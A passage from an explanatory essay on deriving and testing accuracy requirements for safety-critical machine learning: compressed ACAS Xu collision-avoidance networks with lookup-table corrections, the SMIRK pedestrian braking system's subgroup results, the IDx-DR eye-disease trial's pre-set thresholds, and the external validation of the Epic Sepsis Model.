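W is the size of the networks, T their training accuracy, N the number of grid points and b the number of bytes per stored point. VCAS has 36.5 million grid points in all, and each takes about 280 bytes to store. Christensen and colleagues calculate that a more compact format would need 17 bytes per point, four for each of the four inputs and one for the advisory.

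| Training accuracy | Points to store | Total at 280 bytes per point | Total at 17 bytes per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1,824,000 | 489 MiB | 31 MiB |
| 97.77% | 814,000 | 219 MiB | 15 MiB |
| 99% | 365,000 | 99 MiB | 7 MiB |
| 99.9% | 36,500 | 11 MiB | 2 MiB |

The available memory therefore determines the required training accuracy. With a 120 MB budget, VCAS needs at least 98.8% training accuracy in the current format, but its networks reach only 97.77%. The compact format would lower the requirement to 80.9%.

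A network that meets the budget may still be unnecessary. Since these networks learned only the best advisory, a list of advisories in grid order could replace them. The list would not need to store the inputs, so at one byte per point it would take about 35 MiB for VCAS and 2 MiB for HCAS. The VCAS Safety Net is more than six times larger than its list, and the HCAS networks are larger than theirs even without the lookup table. With the compact format, the VCAS Safety Net would be smaller than the list only if training accuracy were above about 94.4%.

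Christensen and colleagues instead compare their systems with the 4 GiB that ACAS X itself needs, and report reductions of almost three orders of magnitude for HCAS and slightly more than one for VCAS. But ACAS X covers far more situations and also stores the scores, so much of the reduction comes from the simpler task.

### The argument for a gap of zero

Christensen and colleagues argue that because the developers of a Safety Net have checked every permitted input and stored a correction for every error, its generalisation gap is exactly zero, which meets EASA's demand for a generalisation bound. Unlike the bounds from learning theory, this one has no probability of being wrong. They argue that the same check meets EASA's objectives for measuring test performance and verifying the network against its requirements. A poor network would also meet them, but it would need a larger lookup table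 of corrections.

Even a network that guesses would have a zero gap here, so the valuable result is that the combined system makes no errors on the grid. The network alone is 97.77% accurate when every grid point counts equally, but aircraft meet some encounters much more often than others, so its error rate in use could be well above 2.23%. The combined system's error rate on the grid is zero regardless of how often each point comes up.

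The result also depends on which computer runs the check. If a network's outputs for two advisories are almost equal, a small difference in how the onboard computer rounds numbers could swap them, and the lookup table would not contain that point. Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, therefore recommend checking the network on the computer that will run it, or on an accurate simulation of it. Their networks, which also round their inputs to a grid, had 860,672 possible inputs. Checking all of them took less than a second, whereas a tool that analyses the internal calculations took 171 seconds to check a single safety property for the larger of two networks.

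### Between the grid points

Real distances and angles rarely fall on the grid. A Safety Net guarantees that the aircraft gets the table's advice for the nearest grid point, but that advice may not suit the actual encounter. Bearings in HCAS are 9° apart, so rounding can change the intruder's bearing by up to 4.5°. At 7,000 feet, a 4.5° error places the intruder about 550 feet to the side of its true position. Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, count anything closer than 500 feet as a collision.

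Rounding to the nearest grid point has some support. Julian and colleagues describe ACAS Xu as doing this, and Jia and Rinard cite their simulations as evidence that it gives effective advice. Christensen and colleagues, however, say that the original systems interpolate between points. Simulations also cover only a sample of encounters, so the evidence for inputs between grid points is again statistical.

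Damour and colleagues avoided this limitation by checking continuous regions. They fixed the speeds and the time to loss of vertical separation, then divided the remaining three inputs into 304,000 boxes with grid points as corners. For each box, verification software found every advisory the network could give inside it. If the table gives "weak left" at some corners and "strong left" at the others, the network may give either inside the box, but if it could also give "weak right", the lookup table is used for that box instead. This check covers every input in the box, including those between grid points, although it allows some freedom where the corners differ. It also takes much more computation than checking individual points.

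Neither method follows an encounter over time, although each turn changes the aircraft's next input. Clavière and colleagues model the aircraft and the controller together. Starting from a continuous range of positions, they calculate a region containing every position the aircraft could reach and check whether any of it is within the collision distance. They consider example data an incomplete specification and want evidence about the whole system instead. Julian and Kochenderfer used a related method to verify the safety of both open-source systems. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) reached the opposite conclusion about the networks of an early ACAS Xu prototype.

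### When the table itself may be wrong

A perfect copy of the table includes its mistakes. Boniol and colleagues checked the ACAS Xu tables for ten properties that earlier researchers had proposed as tests for the networks. For example, one kind of property requires the advice to be a strong right turn when a nearby intruder approaches from the left. Four of the ten failed in at least one of the five tables, and the researchers confirmed each failure with a specific encounter. These failures don't prove that the tables are dangerous, because the properties may be wrong for those encounters. But if a property is right and a network satisfies it where the table does not, a Safety Net would replace the network's good advice with the table's bad advice.

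A network can improve on the table by disagreeing with it. In simulations of millions of encounters, the networks that Julian and colleagues trained did better than the table on most measures of safety and efficiency, and slightly worse on one. The researchers attribute the improvement to the networks smoothing out abrupt changes between grid points. Complete agreement therefore shows that the network copies the table faithfully, but the table's safety needs separate evidence.

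ACAS Xu uses the scores to weigh several possible positions when sensor readings are uncertain, and to combine the advice for several intruders. Christensen and colleagues point out that leaving out the scores doesn't change the best advisory at each grid point, but a system that stores only that advisory can no longer do either of these things in the same way.

### Larger tables

HCAS assumes that both aircraft fly at 200 feet per second, whereas the ACAS Xu standard covers speeds from 0 to 600 knots. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a grid for the full range of conditions would have about 1.2 billion points per network. If the networks kept HCAS's accuracy of 99.65%, each would make 4.2 million errors. Storing an error takes 21 bytes (five inputs and an advisory), so the errors of 40 such networks would take up about 3.5 GB, most of the memory the method was meant to save. For the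 errors to fit into 512 MB, the memory of a recent flight management computer, the networks would need a training accuracy of about 99.95%. Checking every point would be easier, taking about 20 minutes per network on one processor core at the speed Jia and Rinard achieved.

The estimate may be too pessimistic, since the five tables that Boniol and colleagues used have only about 450 million points in total. At 99.65% accuracy, the errors could be stored in 33 MB. However, the published networks were far less accurate than that on points where the table entry was a turn.

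Boniol and colleagues avoided the errors altogether by storing the advisories as binary decision diagrams, which reach each advisory through a series of yes-or-no questions and store repeated parts only once. The diagrams reproduce all five tables exactly in about 12 MB. Like the Safety Nets, they leave out the scores, but they need no network and so have no training requirement.

### Which tasks allow this approach

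Jia and Rinard recommend rounding and exhaustive checking for networks with few inputs, provided that the rounded values are accurate enough for the task and there are few enough combinations to check. A Safety Net also needs the correct answer for every combination. Controllers that engineers have already computed as tables meet these conditions. The bearing classifier does not, even if developers round its vibration readings to a coarse grid, because nobody has opened a machine to find the correct answer for every combination of readings.

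Camera images have far too many possible versions to check one by one. A colour picture of 28 × 28 pixels, with 256 brightness levels for each of three colours, has about 10 to the power of 5,664. Even with only black and white pixels, there would be about 10 to the power of 236. There is also no table of correct answers to check against, which is usually why developers want a network. A collision avoidance system can reject an input outside the permitted range by comparing a few numbers with their limits, but no such comparison can show whether a photograph was taken in conditions the network was built for. Developers therefore still have to estimate the runway-sign detector's error rate from a sample of test images.

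## Pedestrian emergency braking: separate requirements for distance and type of pedestrian

The sign detector had one limit on misses for all its images. A pedestrian detector can meet such a limit and still miss one kind of person, or people at the distance where the car has to start braking. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes SMIRK, an emergency braking system whose requirements differ by distance, and also splits the test results by type of pedestrian. SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator. Its developers published the code, the images and the whole safety case, and warn that nobody should use it in a real vehicle.

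SMIRK brakes in four steps:

1. A radar reports an object ahead. If the car would hit it in less than four seconds, SMIRK takes the latest camera image.
2. YOLOv5, a widely used detection network, draws a box around any pedestrian it finds.
3. A second network compresses the boxed part of the image and rebuilds it. A poor copy suggests an object unlike those in the training data, and SMIRK then rejects the detection. This step is called the filter below.
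4. Simple rules check that the result is physically plausible, and the car brakes at full power.

The operational design domain is deliberately limited to a country road on a clear day, with a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

### Where the numbers came from

SMIRK's developers followed AMLAS, a method from the University of York for building safety cases for machine learning. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) calls for performance requirements, which set measurable targets, and robustness requirements, which cover inputs that differ somewhat from the training data. Several of SMIRK's requirements are also based on *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (2020), a study by Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues of a self-driving car approaching a pedestrian crossing.

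| Requirement for the network | Limit | Applies within | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | At least 93% | 80 m | An example in the AMLAS guidance |
| Misses | At most 7% | 50 m | Inspired by earlier work of Henriksson and others |
| False alarms per image | At most 0.1% | 80 m | Inspired by the same work |
| Runs of five images with at most one miss | At least 99% | 80 m | Adapted from Gauerhof and colleagues |
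| Position error | At most 50 cm | 80 m | Gauerhof and colleagues |
| Speed | At least 10 images per second | – | Faster reactions would barely shorten the stopping distance |

The 93% figure has the weakest support. The AMLAS guidance gives it only as an example of a performance requirement. Borg and colleagues checked by experiment that it suited SMIRK, but they did not derive it from an allowed failure rate, as Pai did for the sign detector. A feasibility check shows that a network can reach 93% but doesn't establish whether 93% is enough.

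Gauerhof and colleagues do give reasons for their figures, but for a different car. Their car travels at 60 km/h in a town, brakes comfortably by about 20 km/h every second, and, they say, needs around 50 metres to stop. Steady braking at that rate takes 25 metres, so the other 25 leave about 1.5 seconds to detect the pedestrian and decide to stop. They allow one miss in five images because the next component ignores a change that lasts a single image, and they judge 50 cm a sufficient safety margin. Their camera takes 30 images a second and SMIRK's takes 10, so five images cover a sixth of a second for their car and half a second for SMIRK.

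The 80 metres fit SMIRK's own design, since a car at 70 km/h covers 78 metres in the four seconds before a collision.

SMIRK's hazard analysis rates a missed pedestrian as a more severe hazard than hard braking for no reason, but the driver can still brake for the pedestrian and can do almost nothing about needless braking. The limits on misses and false alarms reflect this. The gap between them is smaller than it looks, because SMIRK can brake after a single image. An isolated miss delays braking by a tenth of a second. But a car that approaches a harmless object for four seconds processes 40 images. With a false alarm rate of 0.1% and independent errors, it would brake needlessly in about 4% of such approaches.

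### Test data and results

The simulator offers eight pedestrian figures. Borg and colleagues ran each through 616 scenarios that varied its speed, direction and distance, and they sent five plain shapes across the road to provoke false alarms. They then divided the data by figure, so that no figure appears in two sets:

- The development data, for training and validation, show a man in casual clothes, a woman in business casual clothes, a businessman and a cylinder.
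- The internal test data show a woman in casual clothes, a man in business casual clothes, a sphere and a cone, in 139,526 images.
- The verification data show a businesswoman, a child, a construction worker, a cube and a pyramid, in 208,884 images. Engineers who had taken no part in developing the network ran this test.

There is no training requirement. The developers used the validation data to set the confidence threshold for reporting a pedestrian so that false alarms stayed at 0.1% per image.

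| Requirement | Internal test, with filter | Verification, network alone | Verification, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate within 80 m, at least 93% | 95.9% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses within 50 m, at most 7% | 0.31% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False alarms within 80 m, at most 0.1% | 0.012% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five with two or more misses | 0.24% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The largest position error was 12.8 cm, and the slowest image took 52 milliseconds. Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets every requirement, but this is doubtful for the last row of the table. The written requirement allows two or more misses in 1% of the runs, whereas the test protocol allows 3%, so a result of 2.3% passes the test without meeting the requirement.

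The detection rate's denominator includes images without a pedestrian, so a perfect network would score only about 96.3% on the verification data. When only images with a pedestrian are counted, SMIRK with its filter detected 98.0% of pedestrians within 80 metres. A detection counts as correct only if the area shared by the network's box and the true box is at least half the area they cover together. If the network finds a distant child but draws the box badly, the result therefore counts as a "false alarm", although braking would be right.

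Without the filter, the threshold allowed more false alarms on new objects. The false alarm rate was 0.1% on the validation data, but 0.42% on the internal test data and 0.21% on the verification data. The only shape in the validation data was the cylinder, which the network had also been trained on. It had not been trained on cones, spheres or pyramids.

### What an average can hide

Suppose a test set contains 10,000 images of pedestrians, 500 of them showing people in wheelchairs. The network finds 350 of those 500 and 9,150 of the other 9,500. Its recall is 70% for wheelchair users, 96.3% for everyone else and 95% overall, so it would meet a requirement of 95% overall recall. A network that missed every wheelchair user could also meet that requirement if it found all 9,500 other pedestrians.

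SMIRK's false alarms are a real example of the same effect. Only about 4% of the internal test images within 80 metres had no pedestrian. On its own, the network mistook a cone or sphere for a pedestrian in roughly one in ten of those, yet its false alarm rate over all images was 0.42%.

For this reason, Borg and colleagues also report results separately for near and far pedestrians, walkers and runners, men, women and children, and people partly outside the picture. Results in the internal test were worst for people partly outside the picture. In the verification data, SMIRK with its filter found only 78% of them. Recall for children fell to 76% beyond 80 metres, where the requirements no longer apply. Within the required distances, SMIRK met the limits on detections, misses and false alarms for children. Borg and colleagues call children the most troublesome group and take this result as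 evidence that the requirements hold throughout.

The published counts suggest that another group fails. The filter added 2,762 misses in the verification data, all of them within 50 metres, and 2,546 of these involved the construction worker. Assuming that the two adult figures appear in about equally many images at that distance, as they do overall, the miss rates within 50 metres are approximately:

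| Figure | Network alone | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| Businesswoman | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Child | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| Construction worker | 0.2% | 9% |

The limit is 7%. The network detected the worker as reliably as the other pedestrians, but the filter then discarded many of those detections, perhaps because nobody in the development data wore work clothes. The 9% could understate the effect in operation, because once the filter has rejected an object, SMIRK keeps rejecting it. A mistake in the first image can therefore prevent braking altogether.

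The braking tests did not reveal this. Borg and colleagues ran 25 scenarios with a pedestrian in the car's path, chosen from 2,430 combinations so that every pair of conditions occurred at least once. SMIRK braked in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started 15 or 20 metres ahead, and a better network would not have helped because SMIRK had already reacted to the first image. The worker appeared in four scenarios, and the team repeated each once with small random changes, for a total of eight runs. If SMIRK failed to brake for the worker in 9% of independent approaches, it would still brake in all eight runs about 47% of the time.

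Under the robustness requirements, SMIRK must recognise pedestrians whatever their size, pose or appearance, but they set no numerical requirement for any group. If the 7% limit had applied to each figure separately, the worker's result would have failed the test automatically.

### How many images each group needs

Separate requirements need larger test sets. With 950 correct answers out of 1,000, as in the earlier example, the 95% confidence interval is less than three percentage points wide. If 50 of 1,000 pedestrians use wheelchairs and the network detects 35 of them, the interval for that group is 56% to 81%.

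To measure recall for a group as precisely as recall for the whole, the testers need about 1,000 images of that group, or 20,000 images in all if they collect them at random. This assumes the group's recall is also near 95%. At 70%, results vary more, and the same precision takes about 4,400 images of the group, or 88,000 in all. The testers need far fewer images if they look for wheelchair users deliberately, but they then have to calculate overall recall as an average weighted by each group's share of real traffic.

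These calculations also assume that the images are independent, which SMIRK's are not. All of the roughly 69,000 verification images in the "male" group show the same construction worker, so they give a precise miss rate for that worker but very little information about men in general.

If testers count people instead of images, and each person is either found or missed, then testing 42 people without a miss would show with 95% confidence that the miss rate for their group is below 7%. Three groups at two distances in two kinds of light make 12 combinations, which would take 126 people and 504 tests if each person appears in all four conditions. Even a network with a true miss rate of 5% would pass any one combination only 12% of the time. To accept such a network more often, the testers would have to allow a few misses and recruit more people.

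### Taking the requirement from human vision

Splitting the data by group shows where a network is weak, but someone still has to choose the minimum for each group. For conditions such as frost, blur or poor light, *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) proposes measuring how much of the disturbance people can tolerate and requiring the network to tolerate as much.

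They first need a scale that applies to all kinds of disturbance. They use visual information fidelity (VIF), an established formula that compares a changed image with the original and equals 1 if the quality is as good. The visual change is

Δ = 1 − VIF

and it is set to zero if the change is invisible or improves the image. A given amount of added brightness can ruin a bright photograph and improve a dark one, so Δ describes the effect on the viewer better than the brightness setting does.

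About 2,000 people took part online. Each image appeared for a fifth of a second, and the participant then answered "car" or "not a car". For each of eight disturbances, the researchers used 1,000 pairs of original and changed photographs from ImageNet, and five people judged every image. The researchers sorted the answers by Δ and looked for the point where people did significantly worse than on the originals, and the point where they began to change their answers, whether or not the answers were right.

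| Disturbance | Accuracy holds up to Δ = | Answers stay the same up to Δ = |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Random noise | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 |

(For brightness, the paper's text gives 0.80 and 0.86 instead.) Each limit becomes a requirement. For example, the network's accuracy with frost up to 0.84 must be no lower than on the original images. With frost up to 0.91, the network must keep its original answers as often as it does when the frost is barely visible. Testers can check the second requirement without labels, since they only compare the network's answers with each other.

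Hu and colleagues tested 13 published image classifiers, and none met the requirements with 95% confidence. On ImageNet photographs, the classifiers lost at most about half a percentage point of accuracy. On the small, blurry pictures of CIFAR-10, they lost between 0.8 and 8 points. On heavily compressed pictures, one classifier ranked second of seven for accuracy but last in the consistency check, which measures whether a classifier keeps its answers the same.

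The failure of all 13 is less serious than it sounds because the test is extremely strict. A classifier passes only if the measured loss of accuracy plus 1.645 standard errors is zero or less, so a classifier with no true loss would pass about 5% of the time. For ResNet-50 with random noise, the measured loss was 0.45 points and the standard error 0.61. To pass with that standard error, it would have had to score a full point higher on noisy images than on clean ones. It already scored 99.5% on clean images, so even a perfect score on noisy ones would not have been enough. Permitting a small loss would make the requirement workable. For example, with a limit of one point and four times as many test images, which would halve the standard error, ResNet-50 would pass with the same measured loss.

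The requirement is also relative. A classifier that is right on 60% of clean images meets it by being right on 60% of images with frost, so an absolute minimum accuracy is needed as well. The limits also do not carry over to other kinds of image. On CIFAR-10, people tolerated frost only up to 0.61. A carmaker would have to repeat the experiment with images of pedestrians from its own camera. It would also have to decide how long participants may look at each image, since a driver watching the road for several seconds can probably make out more than a participant who sees a picture for a fifth of a second.

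### From the simulator to the road

SMIRK's network generalised very well by the usual measure. Without the filter, it missed 0.28% of the images within 50 metres in the internal test and 0.18% in the verification test, on pedestrian figures it had never seen. But the same software generated all three data sets, with the same road and sunlight, and Borg and colleagues note that hardly anything varied between scenarios except the clouds. Comparing such data sets can't reveal a weakness that depends on something the simulator leaves out, such as rain on the lens or a pedestrian with an umbrella.

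The simulator limits the evidence on false alarms even more. Its scenes contain only the objects that a script places there, so the network never had to tell a pedestrian from a signpost or a deer. Borg and colleagues say that how to specify such counterexamples for simulated data is an open question. They also gave all pedestrians one radar signature and all shapes another, and they acknowledge that more realistic signatures might have changed the braking test results.

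They expect the requirements themselves to carry over to real vehicles, and the work on data and deployment to change the most. That seems plausible for limits such as the 50 cm position error, which don't depend on how the images were made, though the test results do. A developer could still train largely on simulated images, which are cheap to produce and perfectly labelled, as long as the test requirement applies to real ones. The gap between training and test scores would then include the difference between simulator and road, and a large gap would show how much the simulation had left out. It could be large, since a single new figure in the same simulator, the construction worker, pushed the miss rate above the limit.

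### ISO/PAS 8800 and later work

When the SMIRK team wrote its safety case, the car industry had no published standard for the safety of AI. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, appeared in December 2024. It applies to safety-related systems that use AI in mass-produced road vehicles other than mopeds. It deals mainly with machine learning and describes properties of AI systems that a manufacturer can use to argue that there is no unreasonable risk. The table of contents of an August 2024 draft lists a section on metrics, measurements and threshold design, then one on deriving safety requirements, which are the steps where SMIRK's 93% had the least support.

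Research since then has continued to focus on the safety argument. *Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and Picardi, 2025) brought the York group's work on such arguments into a reliability engineering journal. Feifel's doctoral thesis, defended in December 2025, deals with camera-based pedestrian detection. He argues that changes in a vehicle's surroundings can expose weaknesses in its network, and that a safety claim therefore needs a structured argument built on verifiable evidence. *PCICF* (2025), a framework for identifying and classifying pedestrian crossing situations, helps testers sort their recordings by situation, which they have to do first if they want a separate minimum for each. ISO had marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision by February 2026.

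## Diagnosing eye disease and predicting sepsis: minimums fixed before the trial and checks at new hospitals

SMIRK's developers chose the limits for their own system and could look at its results whenever they liked. By contrast, the company behind IDx-DR, a system that detects eye disease in people with diabetes, set the minimums before the trial, with input from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and had no access to the system until the trial was over.

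Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Treatment works best early, but fewer than half of patients have the recommended eye examinations. IDx-DR checks for this damage without a doctor reading the images. A worker at an ordinary clinic photographs each eye twice. Several neural networks detect signs such as bleeding and fatty deposits, and a separately trained program combines their findings. The system then reports more than mild disease, no more than mild disease, or insufficient image quality.

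### The IDx-DR trial

Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no known retinal disease at ten US primary care sites. Clinic staff who had never photographed an eye ran the system, IDx-DR, after four hours of training. Professional photographers then took wider, stereoscopic pictures and a scan of the retina's layers. Three expert readers graded the pictures by majority vote without knowing IDx-DR's results, and their grades served as the correct labels.

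Of the 892 patients who completed the procedures, 819 had both a grade and an answer from IDx-DR.

| IDx-DR's answer | Patients with more than mild disease | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| More than mild disease | 173 | 65 |
| No more than mild disease | 25 | 556 |

Sensitivity, the medical term for recall, was 173 / 198, or 87.4%. Specificity, the share of patients without the disease whom the system correctly cleared, was 556 / 621, or 89.5%.

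To find enough cases, the researchers began recruiting patients with high blood sugar partway through the trial. The planned statistical model, which corrects the specificity for this change in recruitment, gave a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%.

The extra recruitment also affects the share of alarms that are correct. In the trial, 173 of 238 alarms (73%) were correct. If only 12% of patients had the disease, about half the proportion in the trial, the corrected figures imply that about 56% of alarms would be correct.

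### Where the minimums came from

The trial's protocol had two figures for each measure.

| | Value to rule out | Target | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 75% | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8–91.2% |
| Specificity | 77.5% | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3–92.7% |

To succeed, the trial had to show that sensitivity was above 75% and specificity was above 77.5%. A system whose true performance on either measure was at or below that threshold would have at most a 2.5% chance of passing on that measure. The targets of 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity reflected the expected enrolment and the regulator's requirements.

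The connection with enrolment comes from the usual formula for the size of a trial:

n = [1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

Here p₀ is the value to rule out, p₁ is the assumed true value, and z depends on the desired chance that the trial succeeds if the true value is p₁. With p₀ = 0.75, p₁ = 0.85 and z = 1.04 for an 85% chance of success, n is 149 patients with the disease, which matches the paper. The paper's figure of 682 patients without the disease corresponds to a 90% chance of success. The trial's protocol, *A Multicenter Study to Evaluate Performance of an Automated Device*, gives a planned sample of 845 patients after exclusions.

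Unlike Pai's limit for the runway-sign detector, neither target was calculated from a tolerable level of harm. In its decision, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, the FDA weighs the harm qualitatively. A missed patient may get treatment late, but the disease progresses slowly and later screenings offer further chances to find it. A false alarm leads to a visit to an eye specialist, which people with diabetes should make once a year anyway.

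The argument about later screenings is weaker than it sounds. In a separate study, the company had 24 patients photographed ten times each, and for 23 of them, IDx-DR's result was the same every time it produced one. Such consistency is desirable, but it also means that a second test soon after a miss would probably miss the disease again. A later screening helps mainly if the disease has become easier to see.

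The pattern of errors is better evidence for the decision. IDx-DR flagged 37 of the 38 patients whose photographs showed a threat to their vision, so 24 of its 25 misses were less severe cases. In earlier studies cited by Abràmoff and colleagues, eye specialists who examined patients directly found only 33%, 34% and 73% of cases by the same grading standard.

### Requiring the score or the confidence bound to pass

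IDx-DR can pass or fail depending on whether the minimum applies to its score or to the lower end of the score's confidence interval. The next table shows how many correct answers it would have needed under three rules, calculated with exact binomial limits instead of the trial's statistical model. In the trial, IDx-DR found 173 of the 198 cases and cleared 556 of the 621 other patients.

| Rule (sensitivity / specificity) | Cases to find | Patients to clear | Result |
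|---|---|---|---|
| Score at least 85% / 82.5% | 169 | 513 | Passes both |
| Lower bound above 75% / 77.5% | 161 | 502 | Passes both |
| Lower bound above 85% / 82.5% | 179 | 532 | Fails on sensitivity |

The second rule decided the trial. Under it, a system that found 161 cases, a sensitivity of 81.3%, would have passed, even though the paper's abstract compares the results with the targets of 85% and 82.5%. The trial is strong evidence that IDx-DR finds more than 75% of cases, but it does not show that the true figure is above 85%.

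Requiring the score to reach 85% gives much weaker protection than it appears to. With 198 cases, a system with a true sensitivity of exactly 85% would pass about half the time, and one at 82% about 13% of the time.

Requiring the lower bound to exceed 85% would take a much larger trial. If the true sensitivity were 87%, the trial would need about 2,750 patients with the disease for an 85% chance of success. At the share of cases in this trial, that means enrolling more than 11,000 people. Ruling out 75% was a reasonable compromise, as long as nobody reads the result as proof of 85% sensitivity.

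The researchers found no significant effect of sex, race, ethnicity or trial site on sensitivity, but with only 198 cases divided among the groups, they could have missed quite a large difference. They also set no separate minimums for subgroups of the kind that would have exposed SMIRK's trouble with the construction worker.

### Patients without a result

The figures above leave out 73 patients. The reading centre could not provide a complete grade for 40 of them, and IDx-DR rejected the images of the other 33.

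Abràmoff and colleagues calculated a worst case in which IDx-DR was wrong about all 40. Sensitivity fell to 80.7%, with an interval of 76.7 to 84.2%. That is below the 85% target, but the interval still rules out a sensitivity of 75%.

Of the 33 patients with rejected images, 10 had the disease. If these 10 count as misses, sensitivity is 83.2%. But clinics are instructed to retest or refer such patients. If all 33 count as referrals, sensitivity rises to 88.0% and specificity falls to 86.3%. A requirement therefore has to specify in advance how to count inputs the system rejects, or the developers could choose the most favourable count afterwards.

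### Why training accuracy played no part

IDx-DR's networks learned from more than a million small pieces of retinal images. Their training accuracy measures how well they recognise particular kinds of damage in those pieces, but the FDA had to judge how well the whole system identifies patients who need a specialist. Even if a network did very well on the pieces, the system could still fail when a clinic worker takes a blurred photograph.

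Even a conventional test set overstated how well the system would perform in the trial. An almost identical system had a sensitivity of 97% on laboratory data, about ten percentage points higher than the trial system's. Experts in the laboratory study graded the same flat images that the system received, while the trial's experts had wider, stereoscopic images, which can reveal swelling that a flat image does not show. In the trial, novice operators also took poorer photographs, and patients were selected less strictly.

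To keep the trial independent of the company that paid for it, a contractor locked the software before the study, held the images and results, and did any maintenance itself. The company could not adjust the system after seeing which patients it missed. The trial therefore measured the finished system, and a training score would not have improved the estimate of how many patients it misses. If IDx-DR had failed, the company could have used training accuracy to help find out why.

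### The Epic Sepsis Model at a new hospital

The trial tested IDx-DR in the kind of clinic that would use it, but hundreds of US hospitals adopted the Epic Sepsis Model based on its developer's own results. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment can save lives. The model, built by the electronic health records company Epic Systems, calculates a risk score for each patient every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold the hospital chooses.

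The first version of Epic's sepsis model is a penalised logistic regression, not a deep network. It adds up weighted items from the patient's record and converts the sum into a probability. A penalty during training keeps the weights small. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that Epic developed and validated the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems, from 2013 to 2015. A model this simple has little capacity to memorise so many encounters, so overfitting is unlikely to explain a poor result elsewhere. The lesson also applies to deep networks because they depend on the same kinds of patient records and labels, and because a test only compares a model's scores with the outcomes, regardless of how the model works.

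*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of these stays, or 7%.

Their main metric was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Epic had reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83, but the AUC at Michigan was 0.63 (confidence interval 0.62 to 0.64).

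With an alert threshold of 6, which was within Epic's recommended range, the results were:

- The model missed 1,709 cases of sepsis, so its sensitivity was 33%.
- It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total, and 12% of those patients had sepsis.
- It identified 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, about one for every 38 stays with an alert.

If staff reassessed patients after every score above the threshold, they would have to evaluate 109 patients to find one who would develop sepsis in the next four hours. Of the patients with sepsis whom the model missed, 60% still received timely antibiotics.

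### Why a held-out sample could not reveal the problem

Suppose Epic had set aside a random third of its encounters during development and tested the finished model on them. The test would have been independent in the usual sense, but its data would have come from the same hospitals as the training data, with the same definition of sepsis and the same timing. It could therefore have shown excellent generalisation even though the model did badly in Michigan.

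The definition relied on billing codes. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the 2021 study's authors, says that hospitals and departments bill differently, so the codes do not reliably identify who had sepsis. A model that repeats the mistakes in these labels scores higher on a held-out set labelled the same way, as it would with labels from the engineers who always record one type of wear as "sound".

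The timing was a greater problem. Epic defined the onset of sepsis as the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests, and antibiotics were also among the model's inputs. A rule that flagged every patient just put on antibiotics could do well in a test using this definition without telling doctors anything new. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later evaluation with 77,000 adults. The model appeared accurate when the researchers included predictions made after clinicians already suspected sepsis and had tested or treated patients for it.

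The Epic sepsis model's performance also varies between hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study that looked for the reasons in more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the model's AUC has ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83 in outside evaluations.

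The labels, timing, hospital and years all changed together, so the Michigan result does not show how much of the drop came from each. Singh objected that the definition of sepsis in Epic's analysis was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients or hospitals, though he did not call the analysis wrong.

### Epic's reply

*Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* (Jercich) reports Epic's response that the study used a hypothetical set-up without the tuning that hospitals should do first. The threshold was low, which suits a rapid response team that wants to check many patients. A higher one would reduce false alarms for doctors and nurses. Epic also said that the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed.

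Tuning the threshold is reasonable, but a poorly chosen threshold cannot explain the low AUC, which is calculated across all thresholds. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms, but the model would find at most the same 33% of cases, and probably fewer. Lowering it would find more cases but also produce more alerts.

Epic also pointed to a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina that associated its system with a 4% reduction in deaths from sepsis. Accuracy doesn't measure whether a system reduces deaths, which also depends on how staff respond to its alerts. A model that is mediocre at ranking patients by risk can still help if its alerts make staff check patients sooner, and even excellent ranking may not help if staff ignore the alerts.

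### The second version

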